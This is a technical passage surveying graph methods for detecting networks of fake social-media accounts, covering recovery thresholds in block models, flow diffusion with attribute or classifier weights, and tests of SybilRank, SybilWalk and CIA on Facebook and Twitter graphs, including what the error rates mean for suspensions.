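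c⁴λ² ÷ (1 − (1 − c⁴)λ²)

With a correlation of 0.9, meaning the groupings agree on 95% of accounts, each 0.3 shrinks to 0.22. The total is then 0.94, and the groups become undetectable.

### From better than chance to every account right

A method can do better than chance and still make too many errors to justify suspending people. In the example, suppose the investigator knew the true group of every account except one and assigned that account to the group with which it shares more links. The assignment would be wrong about 22% of the time, because 11.7 and 8.3 are averages and individual accounts vary a lot. Knowing u as well would reduce the error to about 18%, and no method can do better than that on average.

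Exact recovery means classifying every account correctly. The number of links per account then has to grow with the logarithm of n, since otherwise some accounts have too few links to place. Abbe, Bandeira and Hall (2014), in *Exact Recovery in the Stochastic Block Model*, found the exact condition for links alone. If the linking probabilities are x/n within a group and y/n between groups, their condition is equivalent to

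(√x − √y)² > 2 log n

When attributes are available too, they contribute another term:

(√x − √y)² + s > 2 log n

Here s measures how well the attributes separate the groups, and classifying by attributes alone has an error rate of roughly e^(−s/2). The condition follows from multiplying error rates. If every other account's group is known, links alone misplace an account with probability about e^(−(√x − √y)²/2), and adding independent attributes multiplies this by e^(−s/2). The expected number of errors among n accounts falls below one when (√x − √y)²/2 + s/2 exceeds log n. Abbe, Fan and Wang (2020), in *An ℓp theory of PCA and spectral clustering*, prove that a simple spectral method, which uses the main directions of variation in the data, is optimal for this model.

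For a million accounts, 2 log n is 27.6. The example's links contribute only 0.6 of this, although they provided more than half of what better-than-chance recovery needed. If accounts still have 20 links each but no attributes, about 19.5 of those links must go to the account's own side. If attributes mislabel one account in 1,000, they contribute about half of the 27.6, and 17.6 links to the account's own side are enough.

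### A thousand accounts among a million

A covert network is far smaller than half the platform. The model of a hidden community fits better. It has k accounts that link to one another with probability p, and every other pair links with a lower probability q. Hajek, Wu and Xu (2015), in *Recovering a Hidden Community Beyond the Kesten-Stigum Threshold*, show that the difficulty depends on

signal = k²(p − q)² ÷ ((n − k)q)

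The numerator is the square of k(p − q), the number of extra links that membership brings, and the denominator is a member's expected number of links to outsiders. When the signal is above 1, a spectral method finds nearly all the members. Belief propagation, which estimates each account's odds of belonging to the group and repeatedly updates them from its neighbours' odds, does the same when the signal is above 1/e, or about 0.37. At or below 1/e, no method that looks only at an account's surroundings can beat guessing. Hajek and colleagues use "weak recovery" to mean finding all but a vanishing fraction of the group, which is a much stronger requirement than in the two-group model.

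If 1,000 of a million accounts are fake and each has 100 links to genuine users, chance would give each fake account 0.1 links to other fakes. The signal is the square of the number of extra links to other fakes per account, divided by 100. Belief propagation needs 6.1 extra links per account and the spectral method needs 10, for totals of 6.2 and 10.1.

This is much more hopeful than the guarantees for local search. A fake with 6.2 links inside the group and 100 outside has an inside-to-outside ratio r of 0.06. The group's conductance is then 94%, and the theorems about walks from a seed guarantee nothing at that level. The group is still detectable in principle because an outsider has on average only a tenth of a link into it, about one sixtieth of what a member has.

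However, the example fits the theorem's assumptions poorly. Hajek and colleagues assume that p/q stays bounded and that k is nearly proportional to n (k = n^(1−o(1))), but in the example p/q is about 60 to 100 and k is only the square root of n. They also need the neighbourhood of each account to look like a tree, with hardly any loops, as far out as the algorithm reaches. With 106 links per account, a tree three steps deep would already contain more accounts than the platform has. The range of 6 to 10 links is therefore a rough guide for a group this small.

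*Sharp Phase Transitions in Estimation with Low-Degree Polynomials* (Sohn and Wein, 2025) gives evidence that efficient algorithms fail below 1/e for groups as small as about √n accounts. Sohn and Wein prove that polynomials of limited degree in the data, which capture the best known efficient methods for this kind of problem, do no better there than a trivial guess. But near the threshold, they rule out only degrees up to a constant times k²/n. This ratio is 1 in the example, so the result excludes almost nothing, and a slower but still feasible method might work with fewer than six links.

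### What a behaviour classifier adds

In *Recovering a Single Community with Side Information*, Saad and Nosratinia (2018) add a noisy label to each account, such as the verdict of a behaviour classifier. Let a1 be the share of members that the classifier labels correctly, and a0 the share of everyone else. The threshold for belief propagation falls from 1/e to 1/(Λe), where

Λ = a1² ÷ (1 − a0) + (1 − a1)² ÷ a0

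A useless classifier has Λ = 1 and changes nothing. A classifier that correctly labels 90% of members and 90% of non-members has Λ = 8.1. Because Λ divides by 1 − a0, avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every member when members are rare.

Saad and Nosratinia also give a limit on what any method could do with unlimited computing time. Many sets of 1,000 accounts are possible, and the data must contain enough information to single out one of them. If members expect x inside links and outsiders 0.1 links into the group, nearly complete recovery requires roughly

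(x log(x/0.1) − x + 0.1) + 2 × (information in one label) > 2 log(n/k)

The information in one label is a1 log(a1/(1 − a0)) + (1 − a1) log((1 − a1)/a0). The table applies both formulas to 1,000 fakes among a million accounts with 100 outside links each.

| Classifier accuracy (a1 = a0) | Λ | Inside links needed, belief propagation formula | Inside links needed, information limit |
|---|---|---|---|
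| no classifier | 1 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 70% | 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.7 | 2.2 |

In the last two rows, the belief propagation formula predicts success where the information limit rules it out. Both results assume a bounded p/q, and under that assumption the information limit is always easier to meet, so the results do not contradict each other. Outside that assumption, the counting argument behind the information limit is safer to trust. A classifier with 99% accuracy seems to reduce the lower bound on the number of inside links needed from five to about two. This is a real gain, since such a classifier alone has a precision of only 9%.

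A simulation by Saad and Nosratinia shows how this works on a small graph. They hid 100 members among 10,000 accounts, with about five outside links each, and told the algorithm to return exactly 100 accounts, so precision, recall and F1 are equal. The table gives this score for members averaging half an inside link each and for members averaging four. The second column shows the score from the labels alone, if the investigator picked 100 of the flagged accounts at random.

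| Label error rate | Labels alone | Labels and 0.5 inside links | Labels and 4 inside links |
|---|---|---|---|
| no labels | 1% | 5% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 8% | 25% | 90% |
| 1% | 50% | 60% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

As the theory predicts, weak links and weak labels helped each other, giving 25% together compared with 5% and 8% separately. But with half an inside link and 1% label errors, the algorithm still missed 40% of the group, although the signal was about ten times the threshold. The thresholds apply in the limit as platforms grow, and a graph of 10,000 accounts can be far from that limit. In the last column, most of the result came from the four inside links, and even perfect knowledge of behaviour would have added only 12.5 points.

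All these calculations again assume that the classifier's errors are independent of the links. Sincere supporters of an operation's cause would violate this assumption.

### Known members

An investigator often has a few certain labels, while a classifier offers many doubtful ones. Kanade, Mossel and Schramm (2014), in *Global and Local Information in Clustering Labeled Block Models*, prove that for two equal groups, revealing a vanishing share of the labels does not change the threshold for detecting the groups from links. The labels do settle which group is which. They also make local methods useful, because without any labels a method that sees only an account's surroundings can do no better than guess. Mossel and Xu studied two symmetric groups in which every account has a noisy label. As Saad and Nosratinia summarise the result, belief propagation then makes no more errors than the best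 possible method, under certain conditions.

Known members help much more when the group is small. Kadavankandy, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2016), in *The Power of Side-information in Subgraph Detection*, reveal a fixed share of a hidden community's members and prove that the 1/e barrier disappears. For any positive signal, the error of belief propagation tends to zero as the group becomes a smaller part of the platform. Links to the known members provide the evidence. A member has more of these than an outsider does, and the squared difference, measured against the noise, is

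(share of members known) × signal × n/k

A small k makes the last factor large. The result survives unreliable tips, provided that some known share of them is correct.

The share of known members matters a great deal, though. Kadavankandy and colleagues bound the number of errors, counting both missed members and wrongly flagged outsiders, as a fraction of the group's size. For 1,000 fakes among a million accounts with a signal of exactly 1/e, the bound is 0.7% if the investigator knows 200 of the fakes and 67% if they know 100. With three known fakes, it is 55 times the size of the group, which is no guarantee. The theorem also assumes a very large number of links per account. For an analyst who has confirmed three or four accounts, the disappearance of the barrier is mostly an asymptotic result, and the labels from a behaviour classifier probably carry more information.

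Their simulation is close to the running example in size. They hid 500 members among a million accounts, with about 100 outside links each, and revealed a tenth of the members. With a signal of 1/4, or between five and six inside links per member, belief propagation missed about 11% of the group and flagged as many outsiders. In another run, with a signal of 1/3 and only 80% of the tips correct, it missed about 20%. Both signals are below 1/e, the threshold under which local methods without any labels must fail.

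### When genuine users form groups too

Genuine users form tight communities of their own, but the hidden-community model has only one dense group and links everyone else at random. The opposite extreme is a model that divides the whole platform into equal-sized communities, with the fakes as one of them. The standard threshold then requires the square of the number of extra inside links per account to exceed the average number of links. With 1,000 communities of 1,000 accounts and 100 outside links per account, each account needs between ten and eleven inside links, compared with about six for belief propagation in the model with one group.

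Below that threshold, no method can do better than chance with two groups, but with five or more, a search with unlimited computing time can succeed where no known efficient algorithm does. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) gives evidence that efficient algorithms cannot close this gap when the number of groups is well below n^(1/8), and reports that other researchers have extended the range to √n. Above √n groups, *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (2025) reports that Chin, Mossel, Sohn and Wein found an efficient algorithm that works below the threshold in sparse graphs. A million accounts divided into √n groups would form 1,000 groups of about 1,000 accounts each, so fake networks smaller than that might be easier to find than the standard threshold suggests.

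Known labels can lower the requirement further. When the number of groups is large enough for the share of labels revealed, the algorithm of Kanade and colleagues needs only slightly more than one extra inside link per account. It checks accounts a fixed number of steps from the one being classified. If two of them have the same known label and the paths from them first meet at the account being classified, that account becomes a candidate for the group. However, the algorithm is only guaranteed to be right noticeably more often than chance. The proof also needs labels from all the groups, but an investigator typically knows a few members of one covert network and almost nothing about how the genuine users divide up.

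Kadavankandy and colleagues compared belief propagation with personalised PageRank on two real datasets to test how much a wrong model reduces accuracy. The first was a network of 13,332 words from news reports after the September 2001 attacks, with an edge between words that shared a sentence, and the target was a dense group of 99 words. This network is close to the model, and belief propagation recovered 71% of the group from one seed word, against 63% for PageRank. The second dataset joined each of 9,296 images of handwritten characters to the three images most similar to it, which gives a network with ten dense groups. Belief propagation did worse than PageRank there because it treats everything outside the target as unstructured. Social platforms have many genuine communities and probably resemble the character images more than the news words, so a method that is optimal for one hidden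 group could easily do worse on them than a plain random walk.

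## Theory: growing a hidden group from one seed with attributes

Personalised PageRank grows a group outwards from a seed without modelling the rest of the platform. *p-Norm Flow Diffusion for Local Graph Clustering* (Fountoulakis, Wang and Yang, 2020) introduced an alternative called flow diffusion, and later work proved guarantees for it when attributes guide the spread.

### Filling accounts until they overflow

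Flow diffusion models suspicion as a liquid. The investigator pours a fixed amount onto the seed, and each account can hold only up to its capacity. Any account over capacity passes the excess to its neighbours, and this repeats until no account holds too much. The method returns the accounts that overflowed at some point, leaving out those that received suspicion but never passed any on.

The algorithm repeats one step, the push. When account i holds too much, a push changes three things:

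- the level of i rises by excess ÷ total weight of i's links
- each neighbour j gains excess × weight of the link to j ÷ total weight of i's links
- i keeps exactly its capacity

Each account's level starts at zero, so the accounts with a positive level at the end are those that overflowed. The order of the pushes does not affect the result. At the end, the amount that has crossed a link equals the link's weight times the difference between the levels at its two ends.

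In the eight-account graph, suppose each account can hold one unit and the investigator pours 4.5 units onto a. Account a keeps one and sends 1.17 to each of b, c and d. These three overflow slightly, and the excess moves between neighbours until each fake holds one unit and u, which d links to, holds the remaining half. Since u never overflowed, the answer is a, b, c and d. With up to 4 units only a overflows, and with more than 5 the answer also includes u. The amount poured is therefore a guess at the size of the group. The investigator can try several amounts and keep the group with the lowest conductance.

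The method never has to read the whole platform. Every account in the answer is full, so if each account can hold at least one unit, spreading 2,000 units gives an answer of at most 2,000 accounts, however large the platform is. The algorithm pushes units only from accounts in the final answer, so it needs only those accounts' links and their neighbours' attributes. However, the bound on the running time grows if some links have very small weights, which matters when behaviour sets the weights.

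An account's capacity can also be set to its number of links. A celebrity with a million links can then hold a million units, so a small search that reaches the celebrity stops there before spreading to the followers. Dividing a walk's score by degree serves the same purpose. Fountoulakis and colleagues show that the levels lead to a group of low conductance, with a guarantee of the same square-root form as PageRank's.

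### Weighting links by similarity

Yang and Fountoulakis (2023), in *Weighted Flow Diffusion for Local Graph Clustering with Node Attributes*, use attributes to set the weights. They multiply the weight of each link by

exp(−κ × squared distance between the two accounts' attributes)

where κ sets how strictly the method treats differences. Two accounts with identical attributes keep the full weight, and if κ times the squared distance is 2.3, the weight falls to a tenth.

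Giving the d–u link a weight of 0.1 instead of 1 greatly reduces the suspicion that reaches u in the earlier random walk. After one step, d held a third of the suspicion and passed a quarter of that, 0.083, to u. With the lower weight, d's links weigh 3.1 in total, and u receives 1/3 × 0.1/3.1 = 0.011.

Flow diffusion benefits in the same way, most clearly when the seed is d, which has a real friend, u. With equal weights, a, b, c and u fill at the same rate and all overflow once the investigator pours in more than 5 units, so no amount returns only the four fakes. If the d–u link has a weight of 0.1, the other three fakes are full after 4.1 units, when u holds only 0.1. Any amount between 4.1 and 5 then returns only the four fakes.

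As in CIA, the weights only affect how an account divides its excess, not how much it passes on.

Yang and Fountoulakis's guarantee assumes a random model like the hidden-community model, except that outsiders may link among themselves in any pattern. This is a big advantage because the guarantee holds however many tight groups genuine users form.

The attributes have to satisfy stricter conditions. Each account's attributes are a fixed centre plus random noise, and all members share one centre. Let μ be the distance from that centre to the nearest centre of any outsider, and σ the noise in the noisiest attribute. The theorem requires

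μ to be much larger than σ × √(λ log n)

where λ is at least a constant and measures how strong the attributes are. The total noise over all attributes must also grow no faster than log n. The factor √log n, which is about 3.7 for a million accounts, is there because among so many accounts some will have unusually large noise, and the argument has to hold for all of them at once. Under these conditions a suitable κ gives links inside the group weights close to 1, and makes links to outsiders very weak.

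Suppose λ is also at least of the order of log k + log(1/β) + log(outside links per member), where β is the number of false alarms the investigator will accept, as a fraction of k. The investigator places (1 + β)k units on any one member, and each account can hold one unit. With high probability, the returned set then contains the whole cluster and at most βk outsiders, provided only that the cluster is connected.

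The members can hold only k units between them, so at least βk units must leave. If some member had not overflowed, its level would be zero, and since heavy links join the members, no other member's level could be very high. The weak links to outsiders could then not carry βk units, so every member must have overflowed. The members therefore hold exactly k units, and the βk units outside can fill at most βk accounts.

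The result is strong, but it rests on a very strong premise: every pair of members looks alike, and no member looks like any outsider. Under that premise, an investigator could find the group without any links by comparing every account on the platform with the seed. Yang and Fountoulakis recognise this and point out that using the graph still avoids the work of reading everyone's attributes. That makes the graph useful, but the theorem does not show that links and attributes succeed together where attributes alone would fail.

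A second theorem covers a smaller λ, for which the links to outsiders keep some weight s relative to the links inside. Ignoring terms that vanish for large groups, the answer contains every member and at most

(1 + s/r)² − 1

outsiders per member, where r is the inside-to-outside ratio. Suppose 1,000 fakes each have half as many links inside the cluster as outside, so r is 0.5. Without attributes s is 1, and the bound allows 8,000 genuine users in the answer. If attributes cut s to 0.1, it allows 440.

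The square appears because the theorem requires a cluster so dense that any two members share a contact. Suspicion therefore reaches every member in two steps, and at each step a share r/(r + s) stays inside the cluster, so filling k members takes about k ÷ (r/(r + s))² units of suspicion. For s = 1, *Statistical guarantees for local graph clustering* (Ha, 2019) had proved nearly the same bound for a version of PageRank. Even this second theorem assumes a separation well above σ√log n.

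The condition becomes harder to meet when the attributes come from a language model's numerical representation of text. *Query-Aware Flow Diffusion for Graph-Based RAG with Retrieval Guarantees* (Zhou, Tarzanagh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same push to find relevant entries in a knowledge graph. Its theorem requires a separation well above σ√(D log n), where D is the number of attributes. The experiments represent each entry by 1,536 numbers, so with a million entries the separation would have to be well above 146 times the noise in a single number.

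### Weighting links by a classifier's labels

Raw attributes seldom separate so cleanly, and an investigator may already have a behaviour classifier that combines them. *Local Graph Clustering with Noisy Labels* (Back de Luca, Fountoulakis and Yang, 2023) therefore reduces each account's attributes to one label, "in the cluster" or "not in the cluster". A link keeps its full weight if both accounts have the same label, and otherwise gets a small weight or none. The paper's theory sets it to zero, so suspicion from a seed labelled "in the cluster" spreads only among accounts with that label. The theory assumes that the classifier is right at least half the time, both for members (accuracy a1) and for everyone else (accuracy a0).

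Suppose a platform of a million accounts has 1,000 fakes, each with 50 links to other fakes and 100 to genuine users. Suppose also that the classifier correctly labels 90% of fakes (a1 = 0.9) and 95% of genuine users (a0 = 0.95). Removing the links between accounts with different labels leaves a correctly labelled fake with about 45 links to other correctly labelled fakes and 5 to genuine users mislabelled as fake. The share of its links that leave the group falls from 67% to 10%.

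Nine tenths of the suspicion then stays among the fakes at each step. Filling the 900 correctly labelled fakes within two steps takes about 900 ÷ 0.9² = 1,111 units, so the answer contains those 900 and at most 211 genuine users. In general, again without the vanishing terms, the theorem guarantees

F1 ≥ 1 ÷ [1 + (1 − a1)/2 + (1 − a0)/r + (1 − a0)²/(2 a1 r²)]

The second term in the brackets counts the members the classifier misses, and the last two count the outsiders it includes. The example gives 1 ÷ 1.156, or about 0.87. The theorem's short statement halves the third term, which would give 0.90, but the full version in the appendix gives the formula above. Back de Luca and colleagues also define F1 slightly differently, using the size of the whole cluster where the usual formula uses the number of members found. On the usual definition the example gives 0.85, with a precision of 81% and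 a recall of 90%.

The classifier alone would flag the same 900 fakes and 49,950 genuine users, for an F1 of about 0.03. Diffusion does much better because it reaches only the false alarms close to the cluster, and most of the 49,950 are far from it.

The theorem covers only seeds that the classifier labels correctly. These make up at least half of the members, and 90% of them here. This limit is easy to fix in practice because the investigator knows that the seed is fake and can correct its label.

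The density requirement is more serious. Like the bound for attributes, the proof needs any two members to share contacts, so each member must have well over √(k log k) inside links. For 1,000 members that is 83, so the example's 50 links are too few, although belief propagation could in theory find a cluster of this size with about six. With the constants in the full theorem, the guarantee starts only when each member has at least 235 inside links, and at that point the bound on F1 is close to zero. Even if members linked to more than half of their group, the guaranteed F1 would be about 0.3 at best, with r and the classifier as in the example. The figure of 0.87 is therefore an estimate for very large, dense groups, and simulation is needed to check its accuracy for 1,000 accounts.

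Back de Luca and colleagues also give a condition under which labels are certain to beat diffusion without labels. Roughly, a member must have more links to outsiders than there are members whom the classifier misses, and a0 must be high enough. In the example both numbers are 100, so the condition requires a0 to be 1. Labels may still help there, because the proof assumes that unlabelled diffusion makes the fewest mistakes possible, counting only the seed's own genuine neighbours, when it could easily make several thousand.

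### Simulations

Yang and Fountoulakis tested attribute weights on random graphs of 10,000 accounts, each with 100 attributes. The accounts were split into 20 groups of 500, and members averaged 15 links inside their group and 19 outside it. Attributes helped a great deal once the separation μ reached about 12 times the noise σ. At 3 times the noise or less, using them could give a worse result than ignoring them.

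Somebody who knew both centres could label about 94% of accounts correctly when the centres are 3 times the noise apart, but the weights depend only on distances between pairs of accounts. With 100 noisy attributes, the squared distance between two members averages 200σ² and varies by about 28σ² from pair to pair, while the squared distance between a member and an outsider is only about 9σ² larger on average. With the κ in the simulation, links to outsiders kept about 92% of the weight of inside links, while weights varied randomly by about a quarter, so the method mostly added noise to the graph. A trained classifier avoids much of this because it learns which combination of attributes matters.

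Back de Luca and colleagues ran their simulations on graphs of the same size, with 25 inside links per member. The table gives F1 in per cent for two ways of treating links between accounts with different labels, and the value from the formula above.

| Outside links per member | a1 | a0 | No labels | Cross-label weight 0 | Cross-label weight 0.2 | Formula for weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
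| 14 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 69.2 | 64.5 | 77.8 | 72 |
| 14 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 69.2 | 64.2 | 74.6 | 69 |
| 71 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 9.7 | 48.8 | 37.3 | 51 |
| 71 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 76.7 | 61.1 | 72 |

With 71 outside links, diffusion without labels returned nearly the whole graph, and even mediocre labels raised F1 from 10% to almost 50%. With 14 outside links, the group was already fairly visible, and removing every cross-label link hurt the results because it cut off the 35% to 40% of members whom the classifier had missed. Keeping those links at a small weight worked better. Back de Luca and colleagues conjecture that a positive weight is better when a member has more links to missed members than to correctly labelled outsiders. That will seldom be true of a small network that works hard to reach the public.

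The formula comes within about seven points of the simulated result in every row, although each member had only 25 inside links and the theorem needs well over 56 in a group of 500. It therefore seems to work as a rule of thumb somewhat outside the range of the proof, but applying it to groups with six inside links per member would be risky. In the simulated groups, two members still shared one contact on average, whereas in a group of 1,000 with six links each, hardly any pair would share one. Suspicion would then take more steps to reach everyone, and some would leak out at each step.

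### Tests on real graphs

The real graphs in these tests are mostly networks of researchers, papers and products. Yang and Fountoulakis used two co-authorship networks, with the keywords of each researcher's papers as attributes and research fields as the groups to recover. Across 20 groups, the average F1 rose from 50.3 to 54.6. It rose by 10.6 points for computer graphics but fell by 2.1 for computer vision and 0.5 for information theory. On a network of Amazon products that people buy together, the average gain was only about one point.

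The gain from attribute weights disappeared when Back de Luca and colleagues ran the same method on the same two co-authorship networks in a somewhat different set-up. The method scored below diffusion without attributes on both networks, and on average over six graphs. Their own label method beat both on all six. Starting from a single seed and no other known labels, they ran diffusion without attributes and trained a classifier on the 100 accounts with the highest levels as presumed members and the 100 with the lowest as presumed outsiders. They then ran diffusion again from the 100 presumed members, using the classifier's labels. The label method's F1 was 1.1 to 12.6 points higher than that of the best other diffusion method on each graph, with the largest gain on the computer science network, from 50.5 to 63.1.

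In another test, the classifier learned from 25 known members and 25 known outsiders. On the computer science network, the classifier alone scored 51.5, diffusion without labels 69.7 and the combination 79.6. Labels also raised PageRank's score there, from 70.2 to 75.5, so the benefit does not depend on flow diffusion. But for bioinformatics, one of the fields in that network, the classifier alone scored 85.5 and the combination only 61.9, presumably because bioinformaticians write many papers with people from other fields. The classifier alone also scored higher than the combination on a network of medical papers, 70.4 to 68.6.

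*Adaptive Local Clustering over Attributed Graphs* (Zheng, Yang and Xu, 2025) compared these methods on eight graphs, including friendship networks from BlogCatalog, Flickr and Yelp. Each method returned exactly as many nodes as the true group contained, so precision and recall were equal. Attribute weights improved flow diffusion on most graphs, but usually only slightly. On Flickr, flow diffusion found 13% of the group with or without the weights, and on a graph of Reddit posts the weights reduced its precision from 81% to 59%. Attribute-weighted PageRank did worse than plain PageRank on all eight graphs.

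Zheng and colleagues explain that reweighting links cannot connect two members of a group who never interact. Their alternative first spreads score from the seed by a walk with restarts. Each account the walk reaches then gets a new score based on how closely it resembles the places where the walk tended to end, and a second walk spreads these new scores. An account can therefore score highly because its surroundings resemble the seed's, even without a direct connection. This method found 45% of the group on Flickr and 75% on Yelp, where weighted flow diffusion found only 4%. It is promising for finding operators who keep their accounts apart, but it compares only accounts near the seed, so it would miss a fake in a distant part of the graph. On Yelp, ranking users by attribute similarity alone did just as well.

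None of these graphs contains fake accounts. Researchers do not choose their co-authors to mislead an investigator, and the groups make up a much larger share of the graph than a covert network would. The 15 fields in the computer science network average about 1,200 of 18,000 people, which is why a mediocre classifier could reach an F1 of 51.5 on its own. Links should matter more when the group is rarer, but these experiments did not test this.

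### When the classifier's errors follow the links

The F1 guarantee for labels assumes that the classifier's errors are independent of the links. In the proof, each member links to every outsider with the same probability, whether or not the classifier mislabelled that outsider. So if 5% of all outsiders have the wrong label, 5% of the outsiders linked to the cluster do too.

*Spectral Clustering with Side Information* (Fichtenberger, Kapralov and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on this kind of independence. The paper assumes that the links place all but a small share of accounts in the right group, and that the labels are wrong for another small share. If label errors are independent between accounts, and no account has more than that small chance of a wrong label, the final error rate is the product of the two shares, up to a logarithmic factor. For example, if the links leave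 5% of accounts unclear and 5% of labels are wrong, the final error rate is on the order of 0.25%. No method can do better in general, because the label is the only evidence for the unclear accounts. The paper studies a few groups of similar size rather than one small covert network, but the same reasoning applies. If the labels tend to be wrong for the accounts that the links leave unclear, the error rate can stay near 5%.

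An influence operation is likely to produce this situation unintentionally. Suppose that the 1,000 fakes promote a cause and that each has half of its 100 outside links to a community of 10,000 genuine supporters. The supporters repost the same material at similar hours, so the classifier mislabels them all as fake. It mislabels 4% of the other genuine accounts, so a0 is still 0.95 over the whole platform, and a1 and r are also unchanged.

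Each correctly labelled fake now has 45 links to others like it and 52, up from 5, to mislabelled genuine users. The same calculation now allows about 3,300 genuine users into the answer, up from 211. The guaranteed F1 falls from 0.85 to about 0.35, and most of the people wrongly flagged are supporters of the cause. This is a worst-case bound, and a real search might do better, but the investigator could not detect the problem from a1, a0 or r.

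The same problem is more severe with attribute weights. The separation μ is the distance to the nearest outsider, so one genuine enthusiast whose posts resemble those of the fake accounts is enough to violate the premise. One such person would have little effect in practice, but if a whole community posted this way, its links to the fake accounts would keep nearly full weight.

A classifier that learns from the accounts nearest the seed will probably make mistakes near the seed too, yet the labels still helped on all six real graphs. Some dependence in the errors is evidently tolerable, at least when the groups are large. Dependent errors could also be harmless, for example if the classifier mostly mislabels fans of a foreign pop group whom the fakes never contact. An investigator can check which case applies by sampling the genuine accounts that known fakes link to and measuring how often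 the classifier flags them. In the supporters' example, that rate would be 52%, compared with 5% for the platform as a whole, and the formula should use the 52%.

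## Experiments on networks with known fake accounts

To test a detector, researchers need a network in which they know which accounts are fake. They can add invented fake accounts to a real network, or they can count as fake every account in a real network that the platform later suspended. Either way, they usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine account. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

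### Planted fakes

Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank, their trust-spreading system, on a sample of 10,000 Facebook accounts with about 40,000 friendships. They added 5,000 fakes, linked each to four other fakes at random, and then added random links between fakes and genuine accounts, called attack edges. SybilRank started from 50 genuine seeds. It ranked the accounts well when there were few attack edges, but its AUC was only about 0.70 at 1,500 attack edges, which is less than one for every three fakes. The fakes' conductance was still at most about 7%. The proved limit on SybilRank's errors is uninformative here, because it allows more than 14,000 undetected fakes and the graph contained only 5,000.

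The shape of the genuine region probably matters as much as the number of attack edges. Some accounts in the Facebook sample are 17 steps apart, so about ten rounds cannot spread trust evenly among them. On an artificial network of the same size, where no two accounts are more than seven steps apart, genuine accounts still held visibly more trust per link than fakes at 10,000 attack edges. The position of the seeds matters too. When Cao and colleagues built a genuine region from five communities with few links between them, SybilRank did better with ten seeds in each community than with all 50 in one.

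Jia and colleagues tested SybilWalk, which uses both known fakes and known genuine accounts, on three real networks (Facebook friendships, Enron's email contacts and trust links on the review site Epinions). They copied each network and treated the copy as the fake region. They then labelled 100 accounts on each side and added between 1,000 and 100,000 random attack edges. SybilWalk, SybilRank and CIA all had an AUC close to 1 with fewer than 1,000 attack edges. Above that number, SybilWalk lost accuracy much more slowly than the other two.

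The three networks differ in size, so the same number of attack edges gives each fake a very different number of links to genuine users. On Epinions, 100,000 attack edges give each of the 75,877 fakes an average of about 1.3 such links. On Facebook, which has only 4,039 fakes, they give each fake about 25, compared with about 44 links to other fakes.

Copying a real network is a fairer test than inventing a fake region, because the two halves have the same structure, so a method cannot succeed by detecting an artificial one. The test still assumes that the operator's fakes befriend genuine users at random and are as tightly connected as a real community. It also assumes that fakes make up half of all accounts and that the known fakes are a random sample of them. But in the Twitter data that Gao, Wang and colleagues analysed in *SYBILFUSE*, half of the fakes had no link to any other fake,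 and 90% of the attack edges went to 3% of the genuine accounts, perhaps celebrities who follow back everyone who follows them.

### Suspended accounts on Twitter

Jia and colleagues also ran the three methods on a real Twitter graph with 41.7 million accounts and 1.2 billion links. They treated about 205,000 accounts that Twitter had suspended as fake and about 36.2 million that were still active as genuine. They left accounts that no longer existed unlabelled. Each fake had about 100 attack edges on average. The methods could use 50,000 known fakes and 50,000 known genuine accounts.

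SybilWalk reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for CIA and 0.52 for SybilRank. Of the 80,000 accounts each method ranked most suspicious, 99% were fake for SybilWalk, 30% for CIA and 0.27% for SybilRank. Of accounts picked at random, 0.43% would have been fake.

SybilWalk scored 0.96 in a test that had first removed highly connected accounts with many attack edges, as Wang and colleagues, who include all three of SybilWalk's inventors, later explained. On the full graph, which has 182 attack edges per fake account, it does about as well as a version of SybilSCAR that scores 0.77. Removing popular accounts works very well if a few of them receive most of the attack edges. But an investigator can hardly tell which ones to remove without knowing which of their contacts are fake, and Wang and colleagues left the step out because it takes too much time in practice.

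On the uncleaned graph, the best version of SybilSCAR scored 0.80. SybilRank scored 0.37, which means it usually gave fakes more trust per link than it gave genuine users. These scores come from a sample of known accounts with equal numbers of fake and genuine ones. Wang and colleagues had first sampled 500,000 accounts at random, of which only about 2,500 would have been fakes, and with that sample every method did worse than guessing.

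### From a ranking to a suspension

The AUC does not reflect how rare the fakes are, because it compares one fake with one genuine account, and this graph had 176 genuine accounts for every fake. SybilWalk can also flag accounts as fake when their badness score is above 0.5. Jia and colleagues report that it wrongly flagged 1.3% of genuine accounts and missed 17.3% of fakes. They do not convert these rates into numbers of accounts. Apart from the known accounts, the graph had about 36.1 million genuine accounts and 155,000 fakes, and applying the rates to these totals gives the following result.

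| Accounts flagged by SybilWalk | Fakes | Genuine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 most suspicious | 79,200 | 800 | 99% |
| All others with a score above 0.5 | 49,000 | 468,600 | 9% |
| Total | 128,200 | 469,400 | 21% |

Suspending every account SybilWalk flagged would remove about 470,000 genuine users along with 128,000 fakes. For 90% precision at the same recall, it could wrongly flag at most about 14,000 genuine users (0.04% of them), about a thirtieth as many as it did.

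The same output is much more useful as a list for human inspectors. A precision of 21% is about four times the 5% that the Spanish network Tuenti got from its users' reports. Cao and colleagues record that a Tuenti employee could review 250 to 350 reports an hour. At 300 an hour, the network's 14 inspectors would need about 19 hours each to check the top 80,000 accounts and about 142 hours each to check the whole list. These methods are therefore accurate enough to choose which accounts a person should check next, but far too inaccurate to suspend accounts automatically. The table describes the cleaned graph, and on the uncleaned one an investigator could trust only a shorter list. On that graph, 96% of SybilSCAR's top 10,000 accounts were fake, but those fakes were only about 5% of the total.

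### Small and faulty seed sets

In the Twitter test, the 50,000 known fakes were a quarter of all accounts. The original test of CIA, which spreads suspicion from known bad accounts to their followers, is closer to an analyst's situation. Yang and colleagues had identified 2,060 spammers among 485,721 Twitter accounts. They gave CIA 100 of the spammers as seeds and checked the 4,000 accounts with the highest scores. About 250 were known spammers, so precision was about 6% and recall about 13%. More than a quarter of the 4,000 had posted at least one malicious link, which suggests that CIA had found the right part of the network.

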